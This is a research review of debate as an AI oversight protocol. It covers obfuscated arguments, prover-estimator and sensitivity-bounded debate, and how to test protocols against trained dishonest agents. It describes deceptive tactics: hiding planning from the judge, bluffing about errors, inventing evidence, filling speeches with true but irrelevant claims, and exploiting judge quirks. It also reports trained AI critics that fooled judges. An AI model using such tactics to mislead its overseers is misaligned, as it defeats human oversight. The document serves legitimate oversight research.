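Suppose two debaters are asked whether a certain 600-digit number is prime. It isn't, because it is the product of two large primes. Bob, the honest debater, can run a quick test that shows the number has factors but doesn't reveal them. Alice, the dishonest debater, says the number is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Nine of her claims are true and one is false, but nobody knows which, because there is no known way to factor such a number in a reasonable time.

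Bob has to choose one of Alice's ten claims to dispute, and if he guesses, he has a 10% chance of choosing the false one. Alice then divides the range that claim covers into ten smaller ones, and he has to guess again. The chance that he guesses correctly three times in a row is one in a thousand, and it would take about 300 rounds to reach a single number that the judge could check. The judge therefore almost always ends up checking a true claim, and Alice wins without needing to know where her own mistake is.

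Barnes and Christiano used a similar example but doubted that it would make a real debate fail. Bob could explain that finding factors is much harder than running the test, so his failure to find a mistake in Alice's argument means very little. The obfuscated arguments about physics were harder to dismiss. The questions involved icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every question they had studied.

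In this method, the dishonest debater starts with a wrong answer and picks a related subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way, using another subclaim. Each subclaim gives the debater either something true to defend or a useful false premise. After enough repetitions, the debater has so many false premises that the wrong answer becomes easy to support, even though the debater doesn't know which premises are false.

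A judge who refused to trust any long argument that depends on every step could reject honest arguments too, because they can look the same. The researchers wrote out less than half of each of two honest physics arguments, and each already had about 30 parts. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on one of the final claims. A judge who was 99% sure of each of 30 independent steps would be only 74% sure that all of them were correct. The dishonest debater can also attack an honest argument by saying that it must contain a mistake somewhere, which is what an honest debater says about an obfuscated one.

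The evidence is a set of worked examples, not a count of how many judges were fooled. The researchers were less sure how useful the tactic is in free-form debates, where a liar has easier options. Still, this is the best documented case of determined adversaries overturning a favourable view of an oversight protocol. Barnes and Christiano had hoped debaters could establish the truth of enormous arguments by examining small parts of them. They concluded that this was too optimistic, and that a judge can essentially trust only what the honest debater has enough computing power to verify.

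The later experiments with QuALITY stories provide little evidence about this problem, because the honest debater has read the whole story and can often expose a lie with one quotation. Irving has commented that oversight experiments since the original work lacked the power to detect obfuscated arguments.

### Making Alice find the mistake

One theoretical remedy from 2024 requires the debater to write out the complete argument in enough detail for a person to check. This prevents obfuscation but gives up the main attraction of debate, that the judge only has to look at a small part of the argument.

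In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) keep that advantage by changing each debater's task. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gains points if his next set of probabilities implies that she was right about the direction of his error, and loses points if it implies the opposite. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces Bob's new probabilities. Bob's score is always the negative of Alice's.

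In the example of the 600-digit number, Bob can now say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to. Each of Alice's claims then has a 90% probability of being true, but the probability that all ten are true is zero, which fits Bob's view that the number is not prime. To take advantage of his probabilities, Alice would have to know something about a particular range that he doesn't, but she knows no more than he does. If neither debater can find the false claim, Bob wins.

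But a dishonest Bob could give the same answer when the number is prime. His overall conclusion would then be completely wrong, but each of his ten probabilities would be only slightly wrong, so an honest Alice would gain little by challenging any one of them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for honest arguments that are stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, then

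probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A lower value of ρ means a sturdier argument. For the ten ranges, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each range can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. Suppose instead that Alice claims most of the 99 studies of a drug found it effective, and 66 did. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is only about 4.

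If Alice is honest, has a stable argument and can answer all of its subclaims, her average score is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of subclaims. This holds whatever Bob's strategy or computing power. If Alice is dishonest, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average score to that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin of error. For example, if she is right 70% of the time, she can score at most about 70% of what honesty would guarantee her. This limit applies even if her arguments aren't stable.

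The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. A revision in July 2026 corrected the definition and the proof.

The corrected guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so Alice might still win with a lie on a particular one. Bob also needs more computing power than Alice, and the amount used in the proof grows at least eightfold with each extra subclaim per step. For ten subclaims, this factor alone is about a billion. The protocol therefore suits arguments that divide into a few parts at a time, and Alice would have to group the 99 drug studies before debating them.

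The proof also doesn't give a practical way to train Bob. His best strategy depends on Alice's, and the researchers construct it with a procedure that requires the true answers to all the subclaims. They note that nobody could run this procedure. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but training would still have to find him.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two debaters, Alice and Bob, on QuALITY questions. Both were copies of a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters, and larger models judged the debates. Bob was updated in every training iteration and Alice only in every fifth, so that he had time to adapt to her. The debaters settled into strategies that exploited Bob's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information, rather than learning to reason truthfully.

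Guan and Hou argue that the protocol's incentives don't reliably lead this kind of training to honest play, and that the models' small size isn't the only reason. But these models were so weak that, before training, Bob sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The researchers also trained him to match the judge's labels rather than to beat Alice. The experiment is a reason for caution about relying on the theorem, but doesn't show how capable models would behave.

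### Letting Bob reject fragile arguments

Bob has a much simpler job in the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026). Alice still divides her claim into subclaims, but she must say which are true. Bob then calculates how easily errors in her answers could overturn the conclusion. If the argument is more sensitive than the rules allow, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues from there. At the lowest level, the judge checks a single claim.

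If Alice is lying about the majority of drug studies, at least 17 of the 66 that she calls favourable must be false examples. Bob doesn't need to know which they are, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding a false example. If she claims that only 50 of the 99 studies are favourable, a single false example removes the majority. Bob would then have to check all 50, so the rules let him reject the argument as too sensitive.

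If the rules limit the sensitivity to ρ at each of d levels, a false answer loses a debate with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is one chance in 64. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so one loss is enough to reject her answer. About 190 repetitions would catch a false answer 95% of the time. By comparison, checking every lowest-level claim would take about 970,000 judgements if each claim had 99 subclaims.

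This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate. It holds for each question individually and against any dishonest Alice, even one with unlimited computing power. Honesty is also the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does, which should make training easier. An honest Alice still has to find a suitable argument and be able to answer all its subclaims.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this type can do much better if the judge's verdicts are its only source of information about the judge's views. The number of verdicts required grows in proportion to ρ^d, even if Bob is honest and can see Alice's entire argument. With ten ranges at each of 300 levels, ρ^d is a 1 followed by 300 zeros.

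Alice's argument about the 600-digit number would therefore lose under either protocol, but so would an argument of the same form about a number that really was prime. Both protocols deal with obfuscation by rejecting some correct arguments along with the false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument in a form a computer can check, and use debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. It is unclear how many important questions would fit neither method.

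### What the proofs assume about the judge

In both papers, the judge always gives the same verdict on the same claim, whichever debater makes it and however persuasive the arguments around it are. The researchers also define the right answer to the original question in terms of these verdicts. If the judge would accept a false claim, it counts as true, and an honest debater cannot win by exposing it.

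Rhetoric therefore has no effect in these proofs. In experiments, however, manipulative wording has shifted people's verdicts, and trained critics have persuaded model judges with baseless accusations. A dishonest debater could follow all the rules of either protocol and focus on making one false final claim sound true.

The proofs also assume that everyone can tell whether the subclaims, if true, would establish the main claim. This is easy with a majority vote over 99 studies but much harder in ordinary language. In 2020, dishonest debaters could make a series of true statements with a misleading implication.

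Even a low error rate in the judge could make an honest debater lose. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true final claims. Over 190 repetitions of Li and colleagues' protocol, an honest Alice would have about an 85% chance of losing at least once, and her correct answer would then be thrown out. Asking several judges about each rejected claim would fix this if their mistakes were random, but it wouldn't help with a mistake that most people make. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such systematic human errors as an open problem, along with the possibility that debaters hide information in their subclaims.

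Researchers disagree about how much can be achieved against very capable AI. In August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, at the ILIAD III conference. According to the transcript that gustaf (2026) published in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky expected that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could solve superalignment, the problem of aligning AI far more capable than people. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed.

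The theorems can't settle that dispute. Li and colleagues' result covers a liar with unlimited computing power, but it assumes the liar cannot change what the judge believes about the final claim. That assumption becomes less safe as AIs become more capable.

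## What would a test against a strong dishonest agent require?

*Limited Verification Can Hurt Debate Oversight* reports a small 2026 experiment in which two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about invented countries. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a trading league. The honest debater argued that the league had learned to smelt iron and soon produced more of it than it had of bronze, and that its rival had lost toll revenue. The dishonest debater accepted both facts but called the first misleading and the second a temporary setback. The judge, a third copy of the model, could not see the descriptions of the countries, yet it chose the wrong answer in only 1.9% of 318 debates.

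That could mean that debate works well, or that a liar who confirms its opponent's evidence is easy to beat. The judge may also have guessed some answers from their wording, which the experiment couldn't rule out because it had no baseline with the question alone. To separate these explanations, experimenters need a dishonest agent they can steadily improve while keeping everything else the same. Several experiments have used parts of this design, but none has used all of it.

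### Training the liar on its own

When one model trains on both sides of a debate, the honest copy's progress can hide the dishonest copy's. The two agents therefore need separate training, so that experimenters can strengthen either one alone. Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection to vary each side's strength separately. From a single pool of solutions and critiques, the group calculated the outcome for every combination of selection strengths. But its critics attacked both correct and incorrect solutions, so strengthening them also strengthened honest criticism.

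The simplest version of the test keeps the honest agent fixed and trains only the dishonest one. This is a harsh test, because the dishonest agent can learn the weaknesses of one particular opponent. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, training a generator against a fixed critic gave results similar to or worse than training it with no critic, which suggests that a fixed opponent gives little protection. A second version should therefore let the honest agent train against the improved dishonest agent. If the judge's accuracy recovers, the protocol can handle a strong dishonest agent as long as the honest agent improves too.

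Experimenters also have to check that both agents are still learning, since a steady win rate can mean either that both are improving or that neither is. Kenton and colleagues checked this by matching each player against slightly earlier and slightly later versions of its opponent. Both players improved at first, but neither clearly improved after about 40% of the training.

The experimenters should reward the agent only when the judge accepts a wrong answer, which they can do because they know the right ones. Telling the agent to lie isn't enough, because Kenton and colleagues' generator learned to ignore that instruction when solving the problem was an easier way to win. The experimenters should also give a helpful-only model the same training. If it then deceives the judge much more often than an ordinary model does, the ordinary model's honesty training was probably protecting the judge.

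Researchers could also try to make the model believe the wrong answer, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* found that models are more persuasive when they defend positions they hold. A model that sincerely argues for the wrong answer would be a useful second adversary, but testing with it couldn't show whether judges notice an agent that knowingly hides the truth.

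A result from Kenton and colleagues shows why the reward matters. They told a critic to mislead a weakened judge and then trained it to win. Training discouraged the generator from lying, and it stopped. It did nothing to discourage the critic, which kept inventing arithmetic errors and bluffing, and the judge believed it. Even this critic specialized only partly in lying, because it was rewarded for getting solutions rejected, including wrong ones.

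The dishonest debater's reward should depend on the verdict at the end of the whole debate, because a debater that optimises each speech separately cannot plan ahead. NYU's Alignment Research Group took a step towards this in 2024 by testing each candidate speech against two simulated speeches from the other side. This rewards a speech for remaining persuasive against an opposing case, but the group's debates had only one turn, so the debaters had no later turns to plan for.

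A dishonest agent also needs private reasoning so that it can plan without the judge seeing. Arcadia Alignment turned off its debaters' private reasoning to save money. Its critics then worked through several supposed flaws in front of the judge before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious. A dishonest agent that has to plan in the open may likewise look weaker than it is.

Finally, the liar should train with whatever fact-checking the judge will have. In the experiment with the invented countries, judges could put a few yes-or-no questions to another model that had read the descriptions. With two questions, the liar's win rate rose from 1.9% to 9.4%, and with a smaller judge it rose from 18.6% to 26.1%. Sometimes the fact-checker wrongly contradicted a true statement by the honest debater. In other cases, more common with the smaller judge, the judge checked a true but irrelevant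 statement by the liar and trusted the liar more as a result. Nobody had trained the liar to exploit this, but a liar trained to do so could fill its speeches with true, irrelevant statements for the judge to check.

### A second judge and separate results

A dishonest agent can win by exploiting a quirk of one judge. NYU's Alignment Research Group found that a GPT-4-Turbo judge's error rate rose by 10 percentage points when the dishonest speech began and ended by restating the question with the wrong answer. The repetition adds no evidence, and another judge might ignore it. Experimenters should therefore also test the agent against a second judge that was not used in training, preferably a model from a different developer, and against human judges. If the agent improves only against the training judge, it has learned that judge's quirks. If it also improves against the others, its arguments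 have become more widely persuasive, or the judges share a weakness.

The results should include how often the dishonest agent concedes, how often the judge rejects its answer, and how often the judge accepts an honest agent's answer. The last rate is needed because a judge who rejects everything would catch every lie but would be useless, since it would also reject every honest answer.

The test also needs enough dishonest sessions to show a decline. Carro and colleagues had about 90 verdicts for their main debate condition, which gives a result near 50% a margin of error of about ten points either way. An experiment needs nearly 400 verdicts at each level of the liar's skill to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%. Arcadia Alignment ran into a further difficulty with best-of-N. As selection becomes stricter, the result depends on fewer arguments from the pool, so the estimate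 is noisiest where the liar is strongest.

### Plotting accuracy against effort

With these measurements, experimenters can plot the judge's performance against the effort spent on the liar. Engels and colleagues put general capability on the horizontal axis, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues put the agent's average success there. Both measures also rise when a model gets better at telling the truth. Counting the training sessions given to the liar alone would avoid this problem. A logarithmic scale would suit that count, because later improvements usually take more training than early ones.

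The numbers below are invented. They describe two forms of consultancy, A and B, with different rules for questioning the consultant. In every case, the honest consultant is the same and the judge accepts its answer 85% of the time.

| Liar's training sessions | Sessions in which the liar concedes | Lies rejected under A | Lies rejected under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| 100 | 10% | 80% | 79% |
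| 1,000 | 2% | 78% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 77% | 58% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 76% | 35% |

The protocols look the same against the untrained liar. After 1,000 training sessions, they are four points apart, which could easily be chance even with 400 verdicts on each protocol. The difference is unmistakable only after 10,000 sessions.

The concession rates help explain the two curves. If the judge always recognises a concession, then at the start it rejected about 79% of the lies that the liar didn't concede. Under A, that figure falls only to 76%, so most of A's apparent decline comes from the liar no longer conceding. Under B, it falls to 35%, because the liar has learned how to get the judge to accept its lies.

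Overall accuracy would make the problem look smaller because it averages over honest and dishonest sessions. Under B, the share of lies rejected falls by 50 points, but overall accuracy falls by only 25 points, from 85% to 60%.

Two curves that are nearly flat when an experiment stops at 1,000 sessions may not both have stayed flat if it had continued. Suppose B has a weakness that the liar finds by chance once in 10,000 turns, and each session has three turns. The chance that the liar has found it is 3% after 100 sessions, 26% after 1,000 and 95% after 10,000. The weakness has no effect on the curve until the liar finds it. Training then makes the trick more common, and the judge's performance can fall quickly.

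Something like this happened in the 2026 experiment with Qwen models. The judge's verdicts got much worse after roughly 25,000 debates, so a test that stopped just before then would have missed the decline.

A curve can also be flat because the training failed. To rule this out, experimenters could test the same liar under a protocol they expect to be weak, such as a single argument to a judge who can't ask questions. If the liar doesn't improve there either, its failure under the other protocols is little evidence that those protocols resist lying. If it improves greatly there and nowhere else, the flat curve is good evidence that they do, though only up to the amount of training tested.

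### Which adversaries have researchers tried?

Researchers have begun to test debate without quotations that a judge can verify. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, 2025) tested AI debates on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People judged the claims 4% to 10% more accurately with debate than with consultancy. On the COVID-19 claims, accuracy rose by up to 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7% for sceptics who started with the wrong view.

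The table covers question-answering and persuasion experiments up to December 2026.

| Adversary or setting | Tried? | Closest result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Yes | Michael and colleagues: consultants deceived judges in 40% of dishonest sessions | Strong pressure to find better lies |
| Prompted models | Often | Carro and colleagues: debate helped people but not most model judges | Evidence that the models lied as well as they could |
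| Best-of-N | Yes, up to 32 drafts | Khan and colleagues: accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy | Rare tricks, and arguments selected to persuade people |
| Preference training | Yes | Arnesen and colleagues: training raised judge accuracy in debate by 4 points | Training for the liar alone |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Kenton and colleagues: word limits largely stopped critics from exploiting the judge | A critic with more space and a reward only for false verdicts |
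| One-sided optimisation | Partly | Liu and colleagues: manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 points | A trained liar, and an opponent that can reply |
| A model without honesty training, or trained only to defend wrong answers | Apparently not | Wei and colleagues: prosecutors rewarded for persuasion invented more evidence | A test in debate or consultancy with known wrong answers |
| Current frontier models as trained liars | Apparently not | Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 with prompting alone | Any persuasion training |
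| Human judges against trained liars | Not in debate | Wen and colleagues: readers accepted more wrong answers after training, but the code had serious flaws | A sound experiment with an opponent or questions from the judge |
| Tasks without checkable quotes | Yes, with prompted and trained models | Rahman: debate beat consultancy | A liar trained separately from the honest agent |

Researchers have rarely combined these conditions, so the gaps are larger than they appear from the individual rows. People have mostly judged liars that were prompted, or whose arguments a model had selected, while trained liars have mostly faced model judges. People's high accuracy in judging debates is therefore weak evidence of how well they would judge a debater trained against human judges.

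### Cost and danger

A full test would be expensive, but the price depends heavily on the method. Arcadia Alignment's complete set of exchanges took about 52,500 model calls per question, and each further round of argument multiplies that number. The team that trained Qwen debaters estimated that a 100-step run would cost $250, and that four versions repeated three times each would cost about $3,000. For small models, real training can therefore cost less than an exhaustive search through drafts.

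Paying human judges adds to the cost. Liu and colleagues paid participants $4.50 to judge one debate, plus 50 cents if they chose correctly. At those rates, judging the dishonest sessions in the invented example, with 400 verdicts in each of ten cells, would cost about $19,000. A funded research group could afford that, but training a frontier model to lie would need a developer's cooperation and far more computing power.

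Training liars is also dangerous. The prosecutors that Wei and colleagues trained invented more claims even in settings unlike the courtroom, so a model trained to lie about stories might also lie about other things. One argument for training them despite this risk is that such models will appear anyway. Wei and colleagues point out that developers already train models for negotiation and for running businesses, and they expect training that involves persuasion to encourage misconduct unless developers intervene. That is a good reason to study trained liars, but not to release them. Researchers can start with small models and keep the weights private, though a small model's failure to deceive people is only weak evidence that a large one would fail too.

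### Average lies and the best available lie

Some researchers doubt that oversight needs to withstand the best possible liar. A member of the Anthropic team that trained Claude 2 debaters said the team saw debate mainly as a method for low-stakes situations, where average performance matters and an occasional successful lie is tolerable. According to NYU's Alignment Research Group, people who use debate to train a model may mostly want to know whether the model ends up choosing the right side, but using debate to catch dangerous outputs requires much higher accuracy, even against deliberate deception.

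There is a strong case for the average standard when no single verdict matters much. As long as truthful answers earn more reward on average, training can favour the truth despite many mistaken verdicts, as it did for the Qwen proposer. Forcing an agent to lie may also be too severe a test, since the original proposal let debaters choose their answers. Even if a highly skilled liar could beat a protocol, training under that protocol might never produce one, because honesty is easier to learn.

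But training changes which lies a model tells, so the average acceptance rate for lies before training is a poor guide to the rate afterwards. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of honest answers, 40% of ordinary lies and 95% of lies that use a certain trick. If 1% of lies use the trick, the judge accepts about 41% of lies overall, and honesty seems to be a much better strategy. A model that discovers the trick will get more reward by using it than by being honest, so training will reinforce the trick.

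A reasonable standard falls between the two. For a protocol used in training, the dishonest agent should get at least as much optimisation as developers plan to give the real model, and honesty should still earn more reward than the best lie the agent finds. Experimenters should also let some agents choose which answer to defend, to see whether they increasingly choose the true one. Where one accepted lie could do serious harm, a higher average reward for honesty isn't enough, and the share of lies that succeed has to be very low even after heavy training.

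### Is it a test of the judge?

Another objection is that a liar with unlimited optimisation will eventually find some string of words that fools the judge, whatever the protocol. The restated question is an example. NYU's Alignment Research Group removed its effect by training the judge on people's verdicts, without changing the rules of debate. The Anthropic team's debaters learned to sway the judge by opening with the claim that the opposing answer seems correct "at first glance" but the passage supports their own. Training the judge alongside the debaters solved the problem. On this view, the failures call for a better judge and shouldn't count against debate.

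The objection is right that a single result can't show whether the judge or the protocol is at fault. Comparing two protocols can, if the judge and the effort put into the liar are the same under both. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge became more reliable when the generator could reply to the critic, so changing the rules can reduce the effect of a judge's weaknesses without removing them. Using several judges may also help. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts, weighting them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. But the liar in those debates had not been trained to persuade either individual judges or a panel.

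The test should also cover repairs to the judge. NYU's Alignment Research Group checked its retrained judge against the two tricks it already knew about, and neither still worked. A stricter test would let the liar train again on the repaired judge and record how much additional training it needed to reach the same success rate. If that amount grows substantially with each repair, the judge is becoming harder to fool, but if it stays the same, the repairs are only removing individual tricks.
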